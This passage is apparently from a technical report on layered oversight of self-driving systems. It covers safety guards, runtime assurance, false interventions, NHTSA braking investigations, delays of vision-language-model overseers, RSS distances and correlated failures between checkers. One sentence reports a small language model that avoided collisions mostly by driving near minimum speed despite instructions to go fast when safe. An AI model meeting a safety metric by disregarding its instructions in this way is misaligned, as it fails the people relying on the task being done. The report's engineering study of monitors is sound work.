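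The comparison also put the six at a disadvantage, because their corrections had to outscore the network's path and the score rewards progress. A path that averages at least 5 m/s can score 7/12, the same as standing still, even if it leaves too little time to avoid another vehicle. In a tie, the car follows the network's path instead of stopping. *AutoAgent0*'s own emergency braking doesn't depend on the score.

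It's hard to predict what the six would have achieved with the same authority, because more braking would have prevented some collisions but stalled more cars. In the step-by-step experiment, checking and braking alone raised SparseDriveV2's success rate once the obstacle list was corrected, which hints that the six might also have improved.

Each method also drove each route only once. The 2.5-point gap between the unaided driver and AESOP with the manoeuvre library is four of the 160 routes, which could easily be chance. The 17.5-point gap for the uncertainty monitor is much less likely to be chance. Both AESOP versions used the small model Qwen3.5-9B instead of Opus 5, but this probably explains little, because *AutoAgent0* lost only about three points after the same change.

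### A guard that limits the final command

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested an overseer that works as a safety filter with limits that always apply. It checks the throttle, brake and steering command just before the car carries it out. Its five rules limit the command based on obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. If several rules limit the same control, the strictest limit applies.

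The red-light rule applies the stopping-distance formula to the stop line. If 16 m remain after subtracting a buffer and the car can brake at 4 m/s², the highest safe speed is 11.3 m/s, so a car travelling at 14 m/s has to brake.

The obstacle rule is designed to limit unnecessary stops. It checks only objects close to the network's planned path, so a car parked at the kerb shouldn't trigger it. If the network is already steering around an obstacle, the rule checks a narrower zone. The rule also responds to solid radar returns that the network's detector can't classify.

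With the guard protecting TFv6, a stronger driver than SparseDriveV2, success on unfamiliar routes rose from 70.7 to 81.3 percent, while the driving score barely changed, from 79.5 to 80.0. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3 to 3.0 percent of routes, vehicle collisions from 4.7 to 3.3 percent, and collisions with fixed scenery from 15.0 to 7.7 percent. Timeouts rose by five to eight percentage points.

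The guard slightly worsened performance on familiar routes. Success fell from 93.3 to 92.3 percent and the driving score from 90.2 to 86.7. On Bench2Drive, another benchmark with situations familiar to TFv6, success fell from 99.0 to 94.8 percent, so failures became about five times as common. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attribute these losses to cautious safety margins.

Whether the guard helps overall depends on how often the car meets something unfamiliar. The guard raised success by 10.6 points on unfamiliar routes and lowered it by 1.0 on familiar ones. If all failures counted equally, it would therefore raise overall success once more than about 9 percent of routes were unfamiliar. With the larger loss from Bench2Drive, that threshold would be 28 percent. But hitting a pedestrian is worse than being delayed, so a guard that prevents a few such collisions and causes many delays may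 be worth having even when a much smaller share of routes is unfamiliar.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran only the guarded car and took the unguarded car's results from a public leaderboard. Both cars used the same network weights, but differences between the computers or simulator set-ups could account for part of a small change such as the one-point loss. Such differences are less likely to explain a ten-point gain.

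The success rate also leaves out slow driving, which Fail2Drive doesn't count as a failure. The share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3 to 92.0 percent. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case of this problem, in which small language models drove on a simulated motorway. One model avoided collisions in 94 percent of runs, compared with 79 percent for a conventionally trained driver. It did so mostly by driving at close to the lowest speed available, although its instructions were to go fast when that was safe. A low collision count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how fast the car drove and how often it reached its destination.

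### Safe at every step, but unable to finish

A car can avoid every collision and still fail to reach its destination. For example, it may stay safely behind a slow truck, miss its exit, and not have enough charge left to get there another way. A checker that tests only for collisions would approve each step toward this failure.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built an overseer that also checks whether the car can still complete its trip, which has required checkpoints, forbidden areas, a goal and a fuel budget. Before the car follows a command, the overseer predicts the next few steps and rejects the command if any of them would be unsafe or would make it impossible to finish the trip within the fuel budget. The fallback controller then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

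The researchers inserted faults into the planner's commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, and ran each design 108 times in a simple motorway simulator. The faulty planner completed 44 percent of its trips alone, 44 percent with a Simplex overseer that checked only driving safety, and 73 percent with the new overseer. The Simplex overseer detected none of the trip faults because it was not built to check for them and had no information about checkpoints or fuel.

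In all 30 of the remaining failures that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback controller had taken over but could not prevent the failure. They classed 24 of these as driving-safety failures, and 21 of the 30 happened in dense traffic. Slowing down in lane was often not enough to keep the car safe, let alone get it back on course.

In runs without inserted faults, the overseer also wrongly rejected 8 percent of feasible commands when it looked four steps ahead, 11 percent at six steps and 2 percent at eight. The lack of a steady trend probably reflects a small sample, since the success rates in this test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests few runs. Even 2 percent would be far too high for a car that checks its commands many times a second.

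### How rare false alarms add up

Suppose an overseer checks the car's path ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and wrongly vetoes one safe path in a million. That produces 0.036 false interventions an hour, or one every 28 hours of driving. If n independent overseers each have a veto and a false-veto probability p per check, the hourly rate is:

36,000 × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) ≈ 36,000 × n × p

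Four overseers therefore produce 0.144 false interventions an hour, or about one every seven hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have about 4,300 false interventions a day.

Requiring two of the four overseers to agree would almost eliminate false interventions, as long as the errors are independent, but it would also weaken protection. If each overseer detects a real hazard 90 percent of the time, all four miss it in 0.01 percent of cases. A rule that requires two detections fails in 0.37 percent of cases, or 37 times as often.

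Overseers that share sensors or software are not independent. If they always raised false alarms together, four overseers with veto power would cause no more false interventions than one, but they would probably miss the same hazards too. Requiring an alarm to persist over several checks filters out brief errors, but not a false object that stays in view. It also delays the response to real hazards.

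Even very accurate overseers can be wrong most of the times they intervene. Suppose the primary controller makes one mistake every 1,000 hours that would cause a crash, and the overseers catch all of these mistakes. In that time they make one necessary intervention and 144 false ones. If the primary controller improves tenfold and the overseers' false alarm rate stays the same, the ratio becomes one to 1,440. A better controller therefore needs overseers with fewer false alarms, and the value of oversight depends on how often an unnecessary stop causes harm.

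### Unnecessary braking on real roads

Automatic emergency braking, now standard on almost all new American cars, provides some evidence about that harm. It oversees a human driver and brakes when it predicts a collision. According to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2024), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, was investigating unexpected braking in about 3 million Hondas. It had received 2,876 complaints and reports of 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that may be related.

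NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers a separate investigation of about 295,000 Hondas of other models. The agency reviewed 475 reports, three of which alleged a crash. Honda suggested that some customers may not have understood the system's limits, while many owners complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or called it normal. NHTSA counted 347 incidents, including 24 crashes, in an investigation of about 250,000 heavy trucks whose systems may brake for objects they misidentify.

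None of these figures gives a reliable rate. Drivers are more likely to report a crash than a brief jolt, and a report doesn't prove that the braking was unnecessary. But the investigations show that a system designed to prevent collisions can plausibly contribute to them.

Robotaxi investigations provide better evidence because the companies record what their software commanded. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that hard braking by Zoox robotaxis had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Zoox reported that one car braked too hard for a cyclist alongside while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating to overtake. Four days later, another car wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle moving between lanes and braked into its path. Zoox changed the software and later issued a recall, though it had argued that such situations were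 rare and the harm minor.

The agency also investigated Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. It analysed 7,632 hard-braking events and found that the software problem had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured vulnerable road users, according to the trade news site Smart Cities Dive. It is unclear in both cases whether a separate overseer or the main driving software ordered the braking, but the effect on the vehicle behind is the same.

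The Cruise figures amount to one crash per 763 hard-braking events. If the false interventions in the earlier example were equally dangerous, 144 of them would contribute to about 0.2 crashes for each crash the overseers prevented, a net benefit. With the tenfold better driver, 1,440 false interventions would contribute to about 1.9 crashes, so the overseers would cause more crashes than they prevented. These estimates are rough because some of Cruise's hard braking may have been justified and a rear-end collision may be less serious than the crash it replaces.

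Evidence from Tesla cars points to a lower risk. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) opened an investigation after 354 complaints that cars using driver assistance had braked suddenly at motorway speeds. None of the complaints reported a crash. When the investigation closed on 29 June 2026, NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) listed 1,182 reports. NHTSA gave "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" as a reason for closing it, but added that this did not mean there was no defect.

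NHTSA is still asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, from 24 November 2026, proposes delaying stricter braking requirements for major carmakers until September 2031. The rule would require emergency braking to work at up to 90 mph.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

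How hard the car brakes can determine whether an unnecessary stop causes a crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 14 m/s, one 21 m behind the other. The rear driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 6 m/s² and stops after 37.3 m. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 12.3 m, and the rear car hits it because it needed a gap of 25 m. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in 24.5 m, and the rear car stops in time because it needed a gap of only 12.8 m.

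An overseer with weak evidence of an obstacle could brake gently at first, then fully when the remaining distance requires it. This works only if the overseer detects the obstacle early. If a pedestrian steps out just ahead, full braking may be the only useful response, even with a vehicle close behind.

GM Authority's *NHTSA Closes Investigation Regarding Cruise AV Hard Braking Issues* (2024) reports that NHTSA found the risk from a stationary car depends heavily on its location and on whether its hazard lights make it easy to notice. None of the stoppages NHTSA reviewed had led to a crash or injury. That is reassuring about the city streets where Cruise operated, but less so about fast roads, where a driver coming round a bend has little time to notice a stationary car.

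A car can also be partway through a manoeuvre when the overseer intervenes. In one test by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, the network planned a route into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car because no permitted command remained. The benchmark recorded a timeout instead of a collision. On a real road, stopping after crossing the centre line would leave the car in the path of oncoming traffic, and it might be safer to finish passing or return to its lane. A car halfway across a railway crossing has a similar reason to keep moving. In these places, the fallback controller needs a safe route to follow as well as the ability to brake.

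## How much delay can a moving car afford?

Most of the tests described so far ran in simulators that paused until every calculation had finished. Real traffic keeps moving during the calculations, so a correct verdict can arrive too late to prevent a crash. The time available depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the distance to whatever is ahead.

### From response time to following distance

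Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), one of the six overseers that *AutoAgent0* compared with its own, includes a formula that converts delay into distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived it at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance technology. They consider two cars in one lane and ask how large the gap must be for the rear car to stop in time if the front car suddenly brakes. The formula uses these quantities:

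- v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the response time, from the moment the front car starts to brake until the rear car does.
- a is the most the rear car could accelerate during that time.
- b is the braking rate that the rear car is certain to reach afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking expected of the front car, and is greater than b.

In the worst case, the rear car speeds up throughout the response time. It covers vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at b, which takes another (v + aρ)²/(2b). Meanwhile, the front car stops after u²/(2B). The gap has to cover the difference:

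d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the two cars' speeds match, the front car becomes the slower one, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values of 2 m/s² for a, 4 for b and 8 for B. With both cars travelling at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h, the formula gives these distances:

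| Response time | Rear car before braking | Rear car while braking | Front car's stopping distance | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 9.1 m | 117.0 m | 56.3 m | 70 m |
| 0.5 s | 15.3 m | 120.1 m | 56.3 m | 79 m |
| 1.0 s | 31.0 m | 128.0 m | 56.3 m | 103 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds about 4.7 m to the gap, although a car at 30 m/s covers only 3 m in that time. The rest comes from assuming that the car may accelerate during that time and then have to brake from a higher speed.

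If the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates the rule as a theorem for formal verification. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. A higher B makes that less likely but increases the required gap. If the front car could stop instantly, the required gap for a half-second response would grow from 79 to 135 m, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal traffic. They want regulators to set values such as B.

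For a stationary obstacle, u is zero. At 14 m/s with a half-second response, the required distance to the stopped truck is 35.4 m. The earlier figure of 31.5 m was for a car that holds its speed while it responds.

### How long the components take

The response time includes everything between the event and the brakes: sensing, planning, checking and arbitration. *AutoAgent0* reports timings for most of these steps on 12 simulated routes, with SparseDriveV2 as the driving network, and separate timings for the VLMs on 20 saved scenes. The 95th percentile in the table is the time that only one call in 20 exceeded.

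| Component | Median | 95th percentile | Distance at 30 m/s in the median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of one path | 12 ms | 31 ms | 0.4 m |
| Check of a batch of paths | 79 ms | 153 ms | 2.4 m |
| Object detector | 304 ms | 939 ms | 9.1 m |
| Driving network | 397 ms | 1,327 ms | 11.9 m |
| Search for a manoeuvre's best settings | 469 ms | 1,100 ms | 14.1 m |
| Reply from GPT-6 Astra | 4.36 s | 6.82 s | 131 m |
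| Reply from Opus 5 | 4.69 s | 6.39 s | 141 m |
| Reply from Qwen3.5-9B | 8.89 s | 9.68 s | 267 m |

The rule-based check is quick compared with the network it checks, but a vision-language model (VLM) takes at least ten times as long as that network. If a car travelling at 30 m/s had to wait for a typical reply from Opus 5 before braking, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) would require a gap of 300 m. RSS assumes the car accelerates while it waits, but even at constant speed the car would need a gap of 197 m.

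Delay is still a problem at city speeds. In the truck example, the car is 70 m away at 14 m/s and needs 24.5 m to stop. It has to start braking within 3.25 seconds, but all three models typically take longer than that to respond.

The simulator paused during each recovery call, so, as *AutoAgent0* acknowledges, the safety gains don't show that the system would protect a car during a real delay of the same length. The 12 timed routes contained 60 recovery calls in about ten minutes of simulated driving. At Opus 5's median of 4.18 seconds per call in those runs, the calls would add up to about four minutes of waiting. These routes are deliberately difficult, so ordinary driving would probably need fewer calls.

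### Average and worst-case time

Hasuo defines ρ as the maximum response time, so the guarantee no longer holds if an average is used in the formula. Two cars at 30 m/s would need a gap of 74 m if the median time of the driving network in the table were the whole response time, and 119 m if its 95th percentile were.

A component that runs 20 times a second exceeds even its 95th-percentile delay about once a second. For the VLMs, the 95th percentile depends on the one or two slowest of only 20 replies. A model that the car reaches over a network has no maximum delay, because no reply comes if the connection is lost.

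Engineers can still limit the response time with a timer. If a check hasn't finished by its deadline, the system stops waiting and uses a fallback. The response time is then at most the deadline plus the time the fallback needs, however slow the model is. In Mehmood and colleagues' version of Simplex, for example, the car continues with its stored plan when a check runs late. The timer and the fallback must run where the slow software can't block them.

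If the deadline for the batch check were set at its 95th-percentile time of 153 ms, one check in 20 would miss it. A car that braked every time a check was late would hardly be able to drive. Designers can allow more time and accept a larger following distance, or give the car a stored plan that stays safe through several missed checks.

### Checks in series and in parallel

When checks run in series, their times add up. Three checks that take 10, 30 and 80 ms need 120 ms in series but only 80 ms in parallel, if they don't compete for the same processor. However, a system that waits for every check is late more often. If each of four independent overseers misses its deadline 1 percent of the time, at least one is late 3.9 percent of the time.

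If any overseer can veto a path, the arbiter can brake at the first objection. It needs every overseer's answer only to approve a path, so it can decide to stop sooner than it can decide to continue.

Some steps can't run in parallel. A checker can't test a path before the network has produced it, although it can prepare its list of obstacles in the meantime. That list can be out of date. *AutoAgent0*'s detector runs on every fourth control step, so a pedestrian who steps out just after one run may be missing from the list for 0.2 seconds before the next run begins.

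### Braking while a slow model reasons

The simplest remedy for a slow model is to let fast rules brake the car without waiting for it. In the truck example, the checker rejects the path when the truck is 56 m away. If the car starts braking half a second later, it comes to a stop 4 seconds after the rejection, slightly before Opus 5 typically replies. Waiting for the reply then delays the passengers but doesn't endanger them.

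At 30 m/s this works less well. After 4.69 seconds, including the same half-second, the car is still travelling at about 13 m/s and is 106 m beyond the point where its camera took the picture. The reply may be stale, describing a gap in traffic that has since closed. Braking hard also endangers the vehicles behind, so the car can't do it every time it queries the model. If the fast rules miss the hazard, the car keeps its speed while the model reasons.

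*DrivingBench* (2026) tested VLMs as drivers of a real Toyota Corolla. The car kept moving while they reasoned, as long as a command was still running. The median time to a new motion command was 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra and 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. When the car accepted a command from Astra, it had typically travelled about 4 m since the model's last image. At 14 m/s, it would travel 69 m in 4.9 seconds.

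Letting commands expire limits how far the car travels on an old decision, but it also made turns harder in these tests because Fable repeatedly stopped and started. The Corolla's steering took 4.0 seconds to complete 90 percent of a steering change from a standstill, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was rolling.

### Decisions with an expiry date

The optional review of doubtful objects in *AutoAgent0* rejects replies that arrive late or no longer match the object in question. It also discards a stored reply after a set time, or earlier if the sensors agree again. A rejected reply leaves the obstacle list unchanged, so these checks protect the car from an outdated correction but not from the original error.

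*Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) applies the same idea to whole manoeuvres by asking a language model for a decision before the car needs it. Ordinary code first forecasts what might follow each available action, such as slowing down or changing lane. Some forecasts assume normal traffic, while others add a blocked lane or a neighbouring car that cuts in. The model picks one forecast, and the system stores it as a plan with a time limit, a fallback action, conditions that must stay true and conditions that cancel it. For example, a plan might require a gap of at least 12 m to the car ahead and end if the time to collision falls below 2 seconds. If the plan expires or fails a condition, the car takes the fallback action and the system requests a new decision.

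They measure the benefit as "effective lag", which is the time the model calls take minus the plan's time limit. In simulated motorway driving with GPT-5.4 mini, changing the time limit had these effects:

| Time limit of the plan | Effective lag | Implied time for the calls | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | +3.07 s | 4.07 s | 73.4 km/h |
| 2 s | +1.97 s | 3.97 s | 70.2 km/h |
| 4 s | −0.01 s | 3.99 s | 68.7 km/h |
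| 8 s | −3.98 s | 4.02 s | 67.1 km/h |
| 12 s | −7.79 s | 4.21 s | 50.0 km/h |

The calls took about four seconds throughout, so the lag fell only because the time limit grew. The table shows that a four-second plan lasts just long enough to prepare the next one. At 30 m/s, the car travels 120 m during such a plan, and safety over that distance depends on the conditions for cancelling it. Those conditions can refer only to the gap ahead, the time to collision and a score for how far traffic has departed from the forecast, so a red light could not cancel a plan.

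None of the 50 runs summarized in the table ended in a collision, but each lasted only 20 steps, with one decision per second. GPT-5.4 mini also avoided every collision when it chose each action afresh, without stored plans. Qiu and Schotten therefore don't claim greater safety. Ten runs per setting without a collision would be unsurprising even if the true collision rate were well above 10 percent. One of ten Qwen3-235B runs ended in a collision in a variant that replayed stored plans without a second model call to review them, so the conditions alone don't always rule out a bad plan.

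### Rules and plans prepared in advance

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid most language model calls in *REINS* by turning the model's answers into rules that ordinary code can reuse. One stored rule slows the car when the time to collision is under 3.5 seconds and the gap is under 40 m. At each step, the system looks up the rules that fit the scene and scores five possible actions: changing lane left or right, speeding up, slowing down and carrying on. It then predicts the outcome of the best-scoring actions over the next five steps and picks one. This takes 1.9 to 4.6 ms on average, depending on the type of road.

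If no rule fits well enough, GPT-4o proposes a new one. The system stores the rule only if its conditions hold throughout a predicted run. This process takes 1.59 seconds on average, with a 95th percentile of 2.96 seconds. The language model accounts for almost all of that time.

Over 1,000 simulated motorway episodes in deliberately demanding traffic, the memory grew from 88 rules to 145. The share of steps that needed the language model fell from 70 percent in the first quarter to 12.8 percent in the last, and the share of episodes with a collision fell from 7.1 to 5.7 percent. A car that kept its original 88 rules collided in 9.6 percent of episodes, and the best competing planner collided in 12.8 percent.

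The simulator paused while the system acquired a new rule, as in *AutoAgent0*. For real driving, Cui and colleagues propose running the language model in the background while a fallback picks an action in about 2.6 ms. If no rule fits, the fallback picks the action with the longest predicted time to collision and alerts a human.

Even after 1,000 episodes, the fallback language model would be running most of the time, unless the misses come in clusters. The system makes five decisions a second, so a miss rate of 12.8 percent means one miss every 1.6 seconds on average, about as long as it takes to acquire a rule. The reported collision rates don't show how safely the car would drive while waiting for a rule, because in the tests each new rule was ready before the car moved on.

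Stored rules also suit only the traffic they came from. When Cui and colleagues built the memory from recordings of German motorways and roundabouts and then used it on the simulated motorway, the car needed the language model in 86.2 percent of steps during the first 250 episodes and collided in 11.8 percent of those episodes. The collision rate fell to 6.2 percent after 1,000 episodes, but a real car would have to get through that early period safely. The planner can also reuse a bad rule whenever its conditions recur. The check on new rules rejected 18 percent of proposals, and a manual audit found that three of the 57 rules added in the main test were too specific. All of these tests gave the planner clean measurements of the surrounding traffic instead of using a perception system, which could miss a truck.

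Preparing plans instead of rules is limited by how long the car can keep those plans available. Sinha and colleagues' AESOP keeps several recovery routes open while a language model decides, but it assumed a wait of 1.5 seconds. With Opus 5's median reply time, the car would have to keep every route open for three times as long. At motorway speed, it could pass an exit or an empty stretch of shoulder before the answer came.

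### Smaller models and rougher answers

A smaller model may reply sooner, but its reply may be less useful. In tests by Qiu and Schotten, the small model Llama-3.2-3B chose actions in 0.28 seconds, compared with 0.97 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini. Llama avoided every collision but averaged only 9.5 km/h on a motorway.

Small models aren't always faster in practice, either. Qwen3.5-9B was the smallest of the three models in *AutoAgent0* and also the slowest. It shared a graphics processor and lacked some software that would have sped it up, while the two larger models ran on their makers' servers.

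A network could also stop early and give a rougher answer. In *Savvy*, Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo (2024) propose keeping fixed rules in control and giving learned models only as much time as the situation allows. Recognising an elephant as an obstacle in time is more useful than identifying it as an elephant too late. They had not yet tested the design. The project's page, KAUST's *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles Architecture*, attributes a significant share of failures in an NHTSA dataset to AI results that came too late, but gives no figure. The approach works only if the rough answer errs on the side of caution. A network that stops early and wrongly reports an empty road is worse than one that has not yet answered, because a timer can detect a late answer.

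### Whether a single network is faster

A monolithic design has the advantage of not having to wait for checks. With the median times from *AutoAgent0*, a batch check after the driving network would lengthen the response from about 397 to 476 ms and increase the required gap at 30 m/s from 74 to 78 m. These estimates are rough because some of the measured times overlap. The driving network accounts for most of the delay.

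Other large networks have the same difficulty. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stronger driving models that also predict how the scene will develop need 340 to 790 ms per decision. At 30 m/s a car covers 10 to 24 m in that time, and in a monolithic design nothing else could brake meanwhile.

Their remedy is to divide the network into a small, fast part and a large, slow one. The small part produces a path from the latest camera images in about 110 ms, while the large part runs on a separate processor and updates its prediction of the scene once a second. The small part uses predictions based on images that are 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old, so the large part was trained to predict two seconds ahead. Each of the large part's updates takes about 940 ms of the available second, so a slowdown of 60 ms would break the schedule.

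*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change to LMDrive, a driving model built on a large language model. LMDrive needed 89 ms per decision but had only 50, so it repeated its previous command at every second step. The change was to add a small network that can issue a new command at every step. Running this network at every step instead of every second one raised the share of the route completed from 82 to 94 percent and cut red-light violations from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre. Compared with the original LMDrive, the version with a new command at every step completed much more of the route (94 percent against 37) but collided with vehicles more often (11.2 times per kilometre against 3.2). A full step also took 58 ms, 8 ms over the limit, and the simulator again waited for it to finish.

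Some overseers can shorten the car's response time. An emergency brake with its own sensors can act before the network has finished planning, whereas a checker that waits for the network's path always adds delay. Bansal and colleagues' lidar detector processed a scan in 40 ms on one processor core, about a tenth of the median time SparseDriveV2 took to plan, although the two ran on different computers.

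## Is a layered system easier to verify than a single network?

Verifying a driving system means gathering enough evidence that it is safe before people depend on it. There are two arguments that layers make this easier. The first is that engineers can prove a small checker correct, which they can't do for a large driving network, but how much this helps depends on what exactly the proof covers. The second is that if the network and the checker each fail rarely, they should almost never fail together. This assumes that their failures are independent, which experiments have contradicted.

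### How far test driving can go

Without a proof, a company can drive its cars until their safety record is convincing. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock worked out how many miles that would take.

American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a self-driving car has a death rate of F per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the car is no worse than human drivers, testers need so many miles without a death that a car with the human rate would have only a 5 percent chance of matching the record:

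(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

For a very small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the required distance is about 3/F miles. For the death rate of human drivers, that is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet of 3,000 cars, the size of Waymo's in February 2026, would take about one year at the same speed, driving ten hours a day.

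So the figure is now achievable, but it is a minimum. A single death during the test would raise it to about 435 million miles. Estimating the car's death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, and showing that a car is 20 percent safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion, or 41 years for the 3,000 cars. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing a 20 percent improvement in injuries would take only 161 million miles. As a contributor to the SystemSafety mailing list's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion points out, a larger fleet shortens the test but doesn't reduce the number of miles needed.

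Software updates complicate the count because miles driven with one version are direct evidence only about that version. A retrained network may handle stopped trucks better and cyclists worse. If a company replaced its network every month, the 3,000 cars would drive about 23 million miles with each version. Even if nobody died, those miles alone would show with 95 percent confidence only that the death rate was below 13 per 100 million miles, 12 times the human rate. Engineers can use some of the evidence from earlier versions, but then they have to argue that the change did no harm. Kalra and Paddock note that as cars improve, confirming a change in their performance by driving also takes many millions of miles.

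A layered system has an advantage when the driving network is retrained, because the proof of the checker still holds. The miles already driven are harder to reuse as evidence, because the retrained network may trigger different false interventions by the checker.

### When two parts fail together

Layers also seem to reduce the amount of testing needed. A demand is a situation in which the car has to respond to a hazard. By the same formula, about 3,000 demands without a failure show that a component fails at most once in 1,000. If the driver and the checker both pass that test, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in a million demands. Showing that rate by testing the whole system would take about 3 million demands, instead of about 6,000 for the two components.

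The shortcut depends on independence. Let p be the probability that the driver fails on a demand, q the probability that the checker does, and r the correlation between their failures. The probability that both fail is:

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With p = q = 0.001, it grows quickly with r:

| Correlation r | Both fail | Share of the driver's failures that the checker also misses |
|---|---|---|
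| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.1 makes joint failure about a hundred times as likely as it would be if the two failed independently. The checker still misses only one demand in 1,000 overall, but it misses a tenth of those the driver gets wrong, which are the only ones where the car needs it. Correlation also reduces the benefit of better components. If both become ten times as reliable and r stays at 0.1, joint failures fall only about tenfold, whereas with independence they would fall a hundredfold.

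The two components can have correlated failures even if they share no code or hardware. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, attribute much of the correlation to some demands being harder than others. Suppose one scene in 100 is hard, say because of low sun and spray, and each component fails in a tenth of the hard scenes and in none of the easy ones. Each then fails in one scene in 1,000. Even if their failures within the hard scenes are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all scenes, or one in 10,000. The difference in difficulty alone therefore produces a correlation of about 0.1.

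Tests can't easily rule out such a correlation. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Measuring how often two parts fail together takes as long as testing the pair directly, so testing the parts separately saves no time.

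### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to get independence by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

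Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 cases with more than one failure, an estimate derived from the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report.

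Some pairs were far worse than average. One version from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of the same cases. The Irvine version was right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but it would have been useless as a check on the Virginia version. The correlation between the two is about 0.59. Many other pairs never failed together, and an engineer choosing two versions by their individual test results could not have told which kind of pair they had.

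The programmers had made the same mistakes independently. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by looking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote one of the programs that shared several faults with others.

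The experiment has limits. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. A version also counted as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so two versions that failed on the same case may have given different wrong answers, and comparing their outputs could have caught the error. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs and doesn't show that the method is useless. Littlewood and Rushby add that Airbus flight controls have flown with diverse software for a very long time, apparently without a critical failure where the diversity applied. They conclude that diversity helps on average, but that nobody can predict how much it will help a particular system.

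### Do AI overseers share mistakes?

The same doubt applies to using one trained network to check another. In the Fail2Drive tests, the four strongest driving systems all failed when faced with a wall that had a photograph of a road on it. If one of them had been checking another's path, it might well have approved driving into the wall.

Kim and colleagues favour separate safety layers, but they concede that overseers built on large language or vision models may have coinciding errors, because models from different companies may share training data, design choices and evaluation methods. They don't measure how often this happens, and they call for metrics that would. Until someone measures it for the actual driver and overseer, an engineer has no basis for setting r = 0 in the formula.

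According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made ordinary software so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many programs written to the same specification. If a single model writes all the programs, their authorship is less diverse than in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where different students wrote them.

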